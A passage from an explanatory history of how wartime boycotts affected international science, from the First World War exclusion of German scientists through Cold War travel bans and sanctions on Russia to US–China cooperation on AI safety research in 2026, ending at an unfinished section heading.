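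The estimate of $\beta_1$ for the top 1% of research is −1.727. The size of the effect suggests that biochemists' reliance on the other side, as a share of all citations and not only those to top research, was about 0.06 higher than biologists'. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.15 papers a year for each biochemist, which is about 30% of what they would otherwise have published (33% in the study). Ten American biochemists would have published about three papers a year in these journals instead of four and a half.

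The margin of error is wide, with a 95% range from a fall of roughly a tenth to one of more than half. The figure is also predicted from the pattern across all fields and countries, not counted directly from biochemists' papers. The same calculation gives a fall of 55% for Italian physicists, who had relied on research from the other side more than almost anyone.

### The best research and the best scientists

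Output fell most among scientists who had relied on the best enemy research. Each percentage point of reliance on the top 1% of that research reduced output about twice as much as a point of reliance on the top 3%, and more than four times as much as a point of reliance on the top 5%. The ranking is based on how often scientists have cited each paper up to the present. This helps to separate lasting work from fashionable work, but it also favours research that later, mostly English-speaking, scientists could read.

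Scientists who had relied on top research from their allies also published less after 1914, but their output fell about half as much as that of scientists who had relied on enemy research. Both this decline and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The p-value for the difference is 0.136 on the main measure, and economists usually want less than 0.05. The study therefore shows clearly that losing enemy research was associated with lower output, but less clearly that it did more harm than losing contact with allies.

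The economists also looked for effects on major discoveries. For each person nominated for a Nobel Prize, they identified the most cited paper written before that person's last nomination. Before the war, a scientist in a field that relied on foreign research had about one chance in a thousand of publishing such a paper in a given year. The estimated fall for a field like American biochemistry was also about one in a thousand, which would reduce the chance to zero. The sample included only 234 nominees, so this is better evidence of a serious decline than of a complete stop. Nominators' wartime prejudices may also have affected who was nominated, though the economists reduced this problem by counting nominations as late as 1945.

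Another measure of the damage is how many new words scientists introduced and how often patents later used them. The American physicist Albert Hull, for example, used "magnetron" in the title of a 1923 paper, and the word later appeared more than 9,500 times in patents, including some of the first for microwave ovens. After 1914, scientists in fields that had relied on top enemy research introduced fewer new words, and those words appeared less often in patents granted 15 to 30 years later. For a field like American biochemistry, the decline in patent use was about 0.05 standard deviations compared with biology. The effect is small, but it suggests that some of the damage reached technology decades later.

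Scientists who had published more than the median for their field before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest, depending on the measure. But they had more output to lose, and the less productive half lost a larger share of its prewar output.

### What else could explain the losses

War disrupts research in many ways unrelated to foreign journals, such as sending students to the front and putting professors to work on weapons. Iaria and colleagues accounted for many of these disruptions by adding a separate constant for every combination of side, field and year, which removed anything that affected, say, all Allied chemists in 1916. The estimate for the top 1% hardly moved, from −1.727 to −1.667. It also changed little when they left out chemists, and when they allowed for fighting on a country's territory and for its numbers of dead.

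Researchers checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research were no more likely to die in these years than others. The decline in these scientists' output also appeared when the researchers counted only papers in journals from each scientist's own side, so it was not simply the result of losing enemy journals as a place to publish.

These checks leave open one kind of alternative explanation, in which something affected a single field in a single country. Suppose that American biochemists, but not British ones, took on unusually heavy wartime duties. Neither a constant for all Allied biochemists nor a control for American war deaths would remove this effect. But to explain the whole result, similar coincidences would have to have occurred in many countries and fields, and always in the ones that had relied most on the enemy's science.

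### War or boycott

The main equation has a single "after" period, from 1915 to 1930, which combines four years of war, more than seven years of exclusion and boycott, and four years after the exclusion ended. The researchers' summary for the LSE business blog nevertheless attributed the decline in papers to the boycott and presented it as a lesson for American plans to restrict Chinese researchers. The estimates do not support such a precise attribution. Output fell sharply right after 1914, before anyone had organised a boycott, and relative output had still not recovered by 1930.

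Relative to the share of citations to home research, the share to the other side's research was down by 0.22 during the war, 0.25 during the boycott and 0.19 afterwards. But these figures don't fully separate the periods, because they cover references to research from the previous five years, which for a 1919 paper includes work from 1915. A low number of citations in 1919 may therefore reflect the wartime blockade as much as the closed congresses.

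Iaria and Waldinger had found a clearer pattern in their 2015 draft, using a different measure. Authors in the Central Powers had always been less likely to cite Allied work than their own side's. This gap did not clearly change during the war, but it was 141% larger than before the war in 1919–1921 and still 47% larger in 1922–1925. For Allied authors, the gap was 30% above its prewar level during the war, 78% above it in 1919–1921 and 50% above it in 1922–1925. Both gaps returned to their prewar levels after the boycott. We would expect this pattern if the boycott mattered and gradually weakened. But German inflation was also at its worst in the early 1920s, and many German libraries could not afford foreign journals even if publishers were willing to send them.

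The two versions of the research differ on whether citations recovered fully after 1926. This may be partly because the published study used authors' addresses as well as the *Minerva* lists, and so included many more American papers. American science was growing quickly, so Americans would have had more domestic work to cite in 1930 than in 1913 even without the war.

The versions also differ on neutral authors, who cited both sides less during the war in the draft but not in the published study. The published result would support the case that the division between the two sides caused the damage, rather than disrupted shipping, which affected neutral scientists too. But that support is weak as long as the result depends on the method.

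The war probably caused the break, and the boycott slowed the recovery. By the early 1930s, authors in the Central Powers were citing wartime Allied research at normal rates. But they were still citing Allied research from 1919–1921 less than normal in 1932, when the data in the draft end. Iaria and Waldinger conclude that some of it never reached them. Allied authors eventually caught up with German research from those years.

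Nobody seems to have published a direct test of these findings, although Iaria and colleagues made their data and code public. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists dozens of later works that cite their paper, but none has a title that marks it as a replication or critique. The estimates therefore rest on one team's work, and the differences between its draft and final version are a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

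### The case of quantum mechanics

The rapid development of quantum mechanics during the boycott seems to contradict the idea that the rupture held science back. Werner Heisenberg wrote the first paper on the new theory in Göttingen in 1925, while the exclusion rule was still in force. According to an abstract from the University of British Columbia, more than 200 publications on the subject followed within 18 months, most of them by scientists under thirty without permanent posts.

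The study's results are compatible with this success because they concern relative losses. German physicists had one of the world's strongest research communities at home, so they should have suffered less than Italian physicists, who depended on the Germans. The constants for each side, field and year also remove any advance that physicists in the Central Powers made as a group. Finally, the analysis of output covers only people who had a university post by 1914, so it leaves out most of those who developed the theory, including Heisenberg, who was twelve when the war began.

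The study measures what happened to established scientists, so it cannot show whether a younger generation made up for some of the loss. The 2015 draft has some evidence that it did. Iaria and Waldinger looked at when Nobel laureates did their prizewinning work and found a shortage of such work during the war and for three or four years afterwards, longer than after the Second World War. But the amount of prizewinning work began to rise again after 1922, while the Allied academies were still keeping Germans out.

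The physicists could also get around the boycott at Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. In *Knabenphysik*, Kojevnikov counts about two hundred graduate students and young researchers in the informal network around the institute that developed the theory. According to *Something rotten in the state of Denmark*, in Physics Today, the institute also attracted young people from Austria, Hungary and Poland who might once have gone to Germany. In 1922 Bohr went to Göttingen to give a series of lectures on the structure of the atom, which Heisenberg and Wolfgang Pauli attended. Both had trouble finding permanent jobs after their doctorates, according to Physics Today's *Postdocs then and now* (2021). Temporary posts like those in Copenhagen therefore helped to keep them in physics.

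Quantum mechanics is good evidence that a boycott need not stop a field that has strong researchers at home, cheap equipment and a neutral meeting place. Few other sciences had all three. Nobody knows whether the theory would have come sooner without the war, or whether the young physicists who died in the war would have contributed.

### The decline of German

German lost its place as the leading language of science during the twentieth century, and some historians trace the start of its decline to the war and the boycott. In 1909, German publications had supplied 45% of the articles covered by *Chemical Abstracts*, the American index of chemistry. Even while the United States was at war with Germany, Greenfield (1918) told American students in *An Introduction to Chemical German* that they needed the language. He explained that Germans had written most of the world's chemical literature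 and that Germany published more chemistry periodicals than any other country.

Scientists then increasingly formed two communities, the historian Michael Gordin explains in The World's *How did English become the language of science?* (2014). One worked in German, and the other, which included the new unions, worked mostly in English and French. The same thing happened in medicine. In 1920 Allied physicians founded a union against tuberculosis in Paris, with French and English as its official languages, to replace an association founded in Berlin in 1902.

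*The boycott against German scientists and the German language* attributes a lasting decline to the boycott. According to the paper, the western Allies rebuilt international science after the Second World War with the structures and language rules of 1919 and 1920, while American scientists promoted English.

German was still a major language of science years after the boycott had ended. Around 1930 the Berlin publisher Springer earned about 60% of its revenue abroad, so many foreign scientists were still buying German books and journals. German scientists won 16 Nobel Prizes between 1918 and 1932, compared with 15 between 1901 and 1915. The language's steep decline in science came after 1933, when the Nazis drove out many of the country's best researchers, who then published in English.

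The First World War probably damaged German as a scientific language mainly through American schools. Hostility to everything German, together with a general decline in language teaching, produced a generation of American scientists who mostly read and wrote only English. This mattered mainly because the United States had become the leading scientific power by 1945, when people who had been at school in 1918 were running its laboratories.

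## What scientific bodies did in later conflicts

The Second World War is a close parallel to 1914, but the Cold War and the war in Ukraine are not. Like the First World War, the Second was fought between great powers, and it again stopped most scientific cooperation across the front. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades but never openly fought, although American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began a war between a great power and a smaller neighbour. Western governments have armed Ukraine and imposed sanctions on Russia, but they have not sent troops to fight.

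### ICSU and its unions in the Second World War

The geodesy and geophysics union was about to open its assembly in Washington in September 1939 when Germany invaded Poland. Zwart describes how the American hosts went ahead, but the delegates discussed only science and no administrative or financial business. The union postponed its next regular assembly, planned for Oslo in 1942, and held it there in 1948. Joselyn and Ismail-Zadeh (2019), in *IUGG evolves (1940–2000)*, credit the union's survival largely to its British secretary general, Harold Winterbotham, who had begun to secure its money before the war and kept an emergency organisation running. Some of the union's branches continued part of their work, using fees from their own and neighbouring countries.

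ICSU, the federation of unions that had replaced the IRC, held no general assembly between 1937 and 1946. It could not expel the German academies because they had never joined.

The chemists' union did have members on both sides. In 1940 its American president, Marston Bogert, wrote to all of them, asking the chemical societies of the warring countries to stay active. *Rebuilding IUPAC after WWII* (Fauque and Van Tiggelen, 2019) finds that one commission, on chemical analysis, managed to stay active. Its members in Delft and Ghent, both under German occupation, kept in touch with a colleague in Geneva and published their results in neutral Switzerland in 1945.

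The union's Paris headquarters fared worse during the war, because the German occupation authorities moved into the same building. Jean Gérard had been the union's secretary general since 1919. In 1944 the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a leading figure in the French Resistance, accused him of collaborating with the occupiers and demanded his exclusion. Gérard resigned the next year.

The physics union also lost its secretary general, Henri Abraham, whom the Nazis murdered at Auschwitz. In the 1920s he had helped to keep the union idle until Germans could join. The union's archives disappeared during the war. According to Navarro's *The “Happy Thirties?”*, physicists who met in Amsterdam in 1946 wanted to revive the union but agreed that it had failed, partly because it had never had a definite scientific programme.

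### Readmission after 1945

Germany's crimes in the Second World War were far worse than in the First, but this time the victors' scientists, many of whom remembered the last exclusion rule, didn't write another. Schappacher reports that in 1946 ICSU's president blamed the IRC's mixing of politics and science for holding up international cooperation for at least ten years. That April the American committee planning the next mathematics congress said it would hold the congress only if mathematicians of every nationality could come. The council of the American Mathematical Society agreed. It had refused to help pay for the 1924 congress because of the exclusion.

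The physicists nearly lost their international union. When 30 delegates met in Paris in January 1947, the British physicist Charles Galton Darwin proposed closing it because, in his view, it had never done anything worthwhile. Paul Ewald, a German crystallographer who had opposed the Nazis and emigrated to Britain, argued for a new start. His conditions included independence from governments and an invitation to the former enemy countries as soon as politics allowed (Lalli 2024, *From Diplomacy to Physics and Back Again*).

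Even without an exclusion rule, German national bodies waited six years or more.

| Body | Readmission |
|---|---|
| Chemists' union | West Germany and Japan joined in 1951 |
| Mathematicians' union | Germany and Japan were among the ten countries whose membership brought the new union into being in September 1951 |
| Astronomers' union | Germany joined in 1951, almost 32 years after the union's founding |
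| ICSU | West Germany joined in 1952 |
| Physicists' union | The executive committee accepted West Germany in 1952 and the assembly confirmed this in 1954 |

Measured from the end of the fighting, this was only slightly faster than after the First World War, when the IRC took seven and a half years to invite Germany. But the delay had different causes. Germany had no government of its own until 1949, and the mathematicians had no union until 1951, so German mathematicians joined at the same time as the British and French. Japan joined the chemists' and mathematicians' unions while it was still under American occupation.

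The occupying powers also controlled German research directly, which the Allies had not done in 1919. A law passed by the Allied Control Council (1946) made laboratories register their staff and report some kinds of research before starting it. It also ordered the removal of senior scientists who had been more than nominal Nazis. The British government wanted to keep such controls narrow. Stamm-Kuhlmann's *Deutsche Forschung und internationale Integration* quotes a cabinet paper of November 1945 in which the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, proposed to restrict only dangerous fields and to restore communication between German scientists and the outside world.

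The Allies were therefore judging individuals and fields of research, while the IRC had judged countries. The planners of the mathematics congress also judged individuals. They hoped to pay for "decent" Germans and Japanese to attend, and counted on American entry rules to keep out notorious Nazis.

The scientists' memory of the 1920s probably helped, but the Cold War helped at least as much. West Germany was becoming an ally of the United States, and countries friendly to the United States dominated the physics union in these years. Lalli finds that West German scientists' wish to rejoin suited their government's policy of joining the Western bloc. In 1925, by contrast, admitting Germans had meant overruling France.

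### How free circulation became a principle

The Soviet Union stayed out of most unions until after Stalin's death in 1953. It joined the physics union in 1957, and other communist countries followed. The unions now had to deal with countries whose governments did not recognise one another. In 1958 ICSU adopted a principle of political non-discrimination, under which admitting a scientific body did not mean recognising its government.

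The physics union soon applied this to two disputed cases. In 1959 its executive committee accepted Taiwan, and physicists in Beijing withdrew in protest and stayed out for about 25 years. The next year it accepted East Germany, over the objections of the West Germans, who wanted a single German committee. The union's Italian president, Edoardo Amaldi, explained that the committee could not treat two similar cases differently just because they came from opposite sides of the Iron Curtain.

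From 1961, very few East German physicists could get to international meetings, which limited the value of membership in the scientific unions. The unions responded with the principle of the free circulation of scientists, which holds that scientists should be able to attend international scientific meetings whatever their nationality or politics.

### The travel ban on East German scientists

The Western powers did not recognise East Germany or its passports, so East Germans needed a temporary travel document to visit a Western country. These documents came from the Allied Travel Office in West Berlin, run by the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. When East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall in August 1961, the office responded by issuing far fewer of them. In a chapter of Lalli and Navarro's book, the historian Simone Turchetti traces how this became NATO policy. The United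 States had kept an East German ice hockey team out of the world championship in Colorado and wanted its allies to share the blame. In January 1962 NATO declared the travel ban valid in all its member states.

That July no East German physicist could attend a semiconductor conference in Exeter, although the physics union was sponsoring it. The union's president was now Homi Bhabha, an Indian physicist close to Prime Minister Nehru. In January 1963 he agreed to write to William Allis, the American physicist in charge of NATO's science programme, but Allis never answered. The union's secretary general, Pierre Fleury, had advised NATO on research grants, and in the spring he used this connection to get a meeting. He reported to Bhabha that they would make no progress through NATO. ICSU did use Bhabha's letter, citing it when it lobbied the governments and academies of the countries that ran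 the travel office.

The four powers then offered a compromise, which a British minister announced in the House of Lords in July (Hansard, 1963). East Germans could come if they joined an all-German delegation. This suited West Germany, which claimed to represent all Germans, and so offended the East German academy. Some East Germans travelled to a geophysics congress in California that August, but their government refused exit permits to nine crystallographers, and geneticists failed to form a joint delegation for their congress in The Hague. Meanwhile, Eastern European governments began to refuse visas to West German physicists.

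The physics union met in Warsaw in September and called for the restrictions to end at once. In November ICSU's assembly in Vienna went further, pledging to take all measures within its powers to ensure participation without political discrimination, and set up a committee to work on this. A committee member, Harrison Brown of the American academy, pointed out in a newspaper interview that the East Germans were only one case among several. Physics Today's *ICSU and IUPAP* (1964) quotes him on the barriers facing scientists from mainland China and black scientists who wanted to visit South Africa. Two months earlier, Brown had agreed with American officials to keep the travel ban off the agenda of NATO's science committee.

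Denmark, a member of NATO, applied the pressure that mattered. The ban had stopped Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate living in East Germany, from going to Copenhagen to present a medal to Niels Bohr's widow. The Danish ambassador told NATO's council how badly people in Denmark had taken this. At a meeting on 6 November, the West German ambassador defended the ban as a weak response to the Berlin Wall, but offered to drop the all-German condition if East Germans abroad kept out of politics and did not fly their flag.

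On 2 April 1964 the travel office changed its rules. The foreign secretary told Parliament that East German scientists could now visit Britain "in their individual capacities", so long as they did not act on behalf of their state, according to Hansard (1964). France and Italy kept refusing many applicants that year. Hansard (1966) reports that Britain admitted 1,468 East Germans of all kinds in 1965 and refused ten. A minister added that the main obstacle was now the East German authorities.

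Turchetti concludes that the union's leaders drew attention to the ban but did not end it. This seems right, since NATO ignored them for a year and then gave way within months to one of its own members. The scientists also got less than they had asked for. The Western governments agreed to admit East Germans as individuals but conceded nothing to the East German state.

### What the principle did and did not secure

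The unions' main means of enforcement was conference sponsorship, which organisers wanted for the prestige and sometimes the money. From 1974 the physics union refused to sponsor a meeting if the host country denied visas solely because of nationality. In 1981 it withdrew from a conference in Riga, then in the Soviet Union, because Israeli physicists could not attend. ICSU's *Statutes of the International Council of Scientific Unions (Excerpts)* included a similar rule for all the unions and a provision that they should suspend plans for further meetings in a country that could not comply.

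This worked on governments that wanted to host conferences, but it did little to make governments let their own people out. Two Soviet mathematicians, Sergei Novikov in 1970 and Grigory Margulis in 1978, won the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics for researchers under 40, but neither could travel to receive it.

The principle could also conflict with others. In the late 1980s Japan, following United Nations sanctions against apartheid, would give South African scientists visas only if they declared that they held no racial prejudice. ICSU considered this a political test and moved its 1988 assembly from Tokyo to Beijing. Japanese physicists thought ICSU's position untenable, and the mathematicians held their 1990 congress in Kyoto as planned.

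The principle of free circulation covered meetings, but cooperation in research depended much more on what governments wanted. The largest joint project of the Cold War was the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, in which some 60,000 scientists from 67 countries observed the earth, the oceans and the upper atmosphere. Joselyn and Ismail-Zadeh point out that governments paid for it partly because they needed the same knowledge for missiles and submarines. Some of the data never reached the shared archives. Intelligence agents attended the geophysicists' assemblies, so governments that suspected foreign visitors of spying were sometimes right. Even so, Soviet and American scientists could meet regularly, which British and German scientists could not do after August 1914. But the two superpowers never went to war with each other, so nobody knows whether free circulation would have survived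 if they had.

### Russia since 2022

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian scientists and science journalists published an open letter that held Russia alone responsible for the war. Thousands signed it within days. On 4 March 2022 Russia made spreading "false information" about its army a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison, which made such letters dangerous. The same day, the Russian Union of Rectors published a statement supporting President Putin and the war, and more than 200 university heads signed it.

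In 1914, by contrast, thousands of university teachers backed the manifesto's 93 signatories, and only four people signed the protest. The Russian rectors also signed as heads of state institutions, whereas the 93 had spoken only for themselves. Foreign bodies therefore had better grounds in 2022 than in 1914 for treating universities as part of the state, and better evidence that many scientists disagreed with the state.

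Most of them accordingly took action against institutions and tried to spare individuals.

| Body | Measure against institutions | What individuals could still do |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva | Ended cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024 | Russians employed by institutes elsewhere can still work there |
| International Mathematical Union | On 26 February 2022, took its July congress away from St Petersburg and moved it online | Russians could take part, free of charge like everyone else |
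| Germany's main research organisations | On 25 February 2022, recommended freezing cooperation with Russian state institutions and companies | Scientists could keep up personal contacts |
| European University Association | In March 2022, suspended 12 Russian universities whose rectors had signed the statement | It has no individual members |
| Most journals | None on submissions, though several large publishers stopped selling to Russia | Russians could still submit papers |
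| ITER, the international fusion reactor in France | None, and Russia still takes part | Russians can still work on the project |

CERN was slow to end its cooperation with Russia. It suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024), but let the cooperation agreement run until it expired. Such agreements last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice, as CERN (2023) explained when its council decided not to renew. The council consists of representatives of the member governments, so governments made this decision, whereas in 1919 the academies had insisted on exclusion.

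Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that scientists from Russian institutes who already held CERN passes in the spring and summer of 2022 could keep working there until the last day of cooperation, but nobody from those institutes could get a new pass. In the months before the break, a CERN spokesman estimated that it would affect fewer than 500 people (Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*), while the Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* (2024) gives about 350. Some may have found posts elsewhere in the meantime, which would have let them stay at CERN.

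CERN made one large exception, for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, near Moscow, which belongs to a group of states but gets most of its money from Russia. CERN stopped joint conferences with JINR and barred the two laboratories' scientists from each other's committees. But CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that the council chose not to end its agreement with the institute, so JINR still takes part in CERN experiments. A physicist at a Moscow university has therefore lost access that a colleague at Dubna has kept.

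ITER was set up by a treaty between seven members, including Russia, and the treaty has no clause for expelling a member. Each member also builds parts that the others need, and Russia delivered a nine-metre magnet coil after it invaded Ukraine. Russia still had a role in the project in September 2026 despite European Union sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026). The International Bureau of Weights and Measures at Sèvres, which had the firmest treaty behind it, was likewise the scientific tie that lasted best in the First World War.

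### Institutions or individuals

The case for measures against institutions is that they deny a state at war money, equipment and prestige without requiring anyone to examine scientists' opinions. Almost all Russian institutes belong to the state, and some also do military research. Many Ukrainian scientists wanted a complete boycott. Their own laboratories were under bombardment, and they saw no reason for Russian ones to continue as normal.

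The main objection is that an institution is hard to separate from its staff. An experimental physicist in Novosibirsk who signed the open letter works for a state institute because there is hardly anywhere else to work. CERN's rule allows this physicist to return only with a job abroad. The rule ignores nationality, as the wartime laws on trading with the enemy did, which makes it fairer than the astronomers' rule of 1919. But it favours scientists who are young or well known enough to emigrate.

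Institutional measures can also harm the side that imposes them. On 26 February 2022 German astronomers switched off eROSITA, their X-ray telescope on a Russian satellite, about halfway through its planned eight surveys of the sky. The telescope gave Russia nothing it could use in Ukraine, so switching it off harmed German astronomers more than the Russian army.

Measures against individuals could in principle reach only the people who had promoted the war, but those people are hard to identify. A scientist in Russia who says nothing may support the war or may be afraid of prison, and a rector who signed may have feared dismissal. Wehberg's survey of the manifesto's signatories found that many regretted signing within a few years, which shows how unreliable such signatures can be. The European University Association took a reasonable middle course in judging each university by what its head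 had publicly done.

A ban on papers from Russian institutions is the hardest measure to justify. At least one journal, the *Journal of Molecular Structure*, adopted one in March 2022. *Nature* refused, arguing that a boycott would divide researchers and restrict the exchange of knowledge. The Russian state gains little from a published paper, which anyone can read, including Ukrainians. Rejecting such papers also risks repeating the damage that Iaria and colleagues found after 1914.

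Russian scientists have published fewer papers with American and German colleagues since 2022, and more with Chinese and Indian ones. It is unclear how much of this shift the sanctions caused, because many Russian scientists also emigrated, and in March 2022 the Russian government suspended its requirement that scientists publish in journals listed in the main Western databases.

CERN's papers distort the figures further. Its large experiments publish dozens of papers a year, each with authors from many countries, so these papers make up a large share of any country's joint publications. For about a year after the invasion, members of the experiments held papers back from journals because they could not agree whether to name Russian institutes. In spring 2023 they decided to list the authors without the institutes. Databases identify a Russian paper by its authors' institutional addresses,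 so these papers stopped counting as Russian even though Russian physicists were still working on them.

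## Cross-border AI safety research at the end of 2026

The IAA was almost fifteen years old when the war stopped its work. The forums where AI safety researchers from the United States and China now meet are much younger, and the oldest first met in October 2023. AI safety has no equivalent of the scientific unions, whose member countries pay dues and send delegates. Its researchers keep in touch through reports, small meetings, and large conferences that cover all of AI research.

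### Reports and dialogues

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises what scientists know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks. Governments asked for it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned it and put its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Staff at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, share the work. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, chairs the report.

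Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. They had full control of the text, and a panel nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations gave technical comments. The 29 countries include China but not the United States.

Americans did much of the work anyway. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Princeton helped write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the 18 companies that reviewed it. None of the 18 was Chinese, and China took part mainly through a government nominee and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who served as senior advisers. The team also publishes updates between editions, such as *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), which covers technical safeguards. The United Nations has since set up its own Independent International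 Scientific Panel on AI, which has issued its first report, the *Preliminary Report*.

Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. At each meeting, prominent scientists spend a few days together and agree on a joint statement. Meetings have taken place in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR (2026), the institute that Zhang founded. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, and an institute at Oxford University hosted the London meeting.

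The signatories of the IDAIS London Declaration warned that within a year people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that now take the resources of a state, and that the misuse of biology would soon follow (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). They asked governments to treat both as a common threat. This was a shrewd choice of subject because Washington and Beijing share an interest in keeping such tools away from criminals and terrorists, whatever they think of each other.

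A larger group met in May 2026, when the Singapore government held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Two non-governmental organisations, Concordia AI in Beijing and the Future of Life Institute in the United States, helped run the secretariat. The exchange produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) and a companion report on managing AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps.

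One argument for sharing some safety research between rivals is that it gives neither side much of an advantage. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for sales but exchange information on aviation safety. Suitable subjects, on this argument, include methods of risk evaluation and ways for a company or state to prove that it is keeping its promises without revealing secrets. The argument is weaker for other subjects. A test of how well a model can attack computer networks, for example, also shows how useful the model would be to an army.

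Contributors to the *Singapore Consensus* spoke for themselves, not their employers, much as engineers had at the Delft mechanics congress of 1924. This probably made it easier for staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to appear on the same list as staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, which has been under US export restrictions since 2019. The list also includes officials from Britain, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea, and two people from a Chinese state research academy, but nobody from the US government.

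AIR Net, a newer research network, opened in 2025 at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University chaired the opening ceremony and issued a joint statement.

### The government institutes

In 2024 several governments linked their AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, in an international network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Since June 2025 it has had a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose leaders include Yao and Yi Zeng, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

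The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, whose institute became the coordinator, presented the change as a new focus on measurement. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote in an account of the meeting that it would keep advocating for US interests in the network.

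The network's members met again in Seoul in 2026 and finished a guide for outside evaluators at about that time. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, describes the guide, which covers how to choose a test, how to draw out a model's full abilities, and what to record so that others can compare results. Chinese evaluators had no part in writing the guide, though they can read it. The network's next subject is AI agents.

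*AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing also opened direct talks on AI safety in September 2026. At about the same time, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules. The American government evidently doesn't object to talking with China, but it doesn't want the talks to produce an international body.

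### Conferences, co-authors and downloads

Far more researchers meet at the large machine-learning conferences than at any of these events. The best known is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A non-profit foundation in California has run it since 1987 with money from registration fees and sponsors. The 2026 conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 workshops from 477 proposals and divided them among the three cities. Its organisers include people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group, as well as from Google and Microsoft.

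Co-authorship between American and Chinese researchers is easier to measure for AI in general than for AI safety. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the two countries produced more joint AI publications than any other pair, and about four times as many in 2021 as in 2010. But growth slowed to 2.1% in 2021, and the count ends before most of the current restrictions took effect.

The *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities, gives a rough idea of how much researchers in China and elsewhere cooperate on AI safety. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work in China and four in the United States. Of about 90 other contributors, 14 work for Chinese universities, companies or laboratories. These figures are high partly because the organisers wanted a balance. Agreeing on priorities also takes much less cooperation than running an experiment together.

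Most researchers can follow work abroad without a co-author there, because researchers post their papers on free preprint servers, usually weeks or months before a journal or conference publishes them. The main server, arXiv, is American and is funded partly by university libraries and donors. It also hosts the *International AI Safety Report*. A paper posted in Shanghai can be read in Boston the next day, whereas in 1917 a German chemistry journal took about 500 days to reach Harvard.

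Researchers also share the models themselves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Safety researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model, or to retrain it and see whether its safeguards survive. The *Singapore Consensus* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so American researchers can study a leading Chinese model in more depth than Chinese researchers can study a leading American one.

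### NeurIPS and the sanctions list

On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook with a link to a US government database of institutions under sanctions. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) explains that institutions in the database, and people who worked with them, would have been unable to take part. Dozens of the institutions were Chinese, including large telecommunications firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. According to Eduardo Baptista of Reuters, the conference had until then turned away only institutions on a narrower Treasury list, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers.

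Many researchers could not tell how far the rule went. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes uncertainty about whether the rule barred people at these institutions only from submitting papers or also from reviewing and editing them. A conference of this size depends on thousands of unpaid reviewers, so losing those at the affected institutions would have hurt American authors as well.

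The reply from China came within four days. In its *Statement* (2026) of 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology, an official federation of scientific societies, said it would no longer pay for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026. It would spend the money on conferences in China, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. The association also stopped recognising papers accepted by the 2026 conference as representative work. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott.

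The organisers backed down the same day. In an apology on its website, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, and said the database covered many more institutions than American law required the conference to exclude. The narrower rule stayed, and the foundation pointed out that other international conferences have similar rules.

This episode has no close parallel in the 1920s. The IRC's exclusion rule was deliberate and took almost seven years to remove, whereas NeurIPS adopted its rule by mistake, if its explanation is right, and corrected it in four days. The Chinese threat to stay away was credible because Chinese researchers are too numerous for the conference to do without. But the episode also showed that a foundation in California must obey American sanctions wherever it holds its meetings. If the government added the same institutions to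 the Treasury list, the organisers could not reverse the exclusion themselves.

### Grants, security reviews and travel

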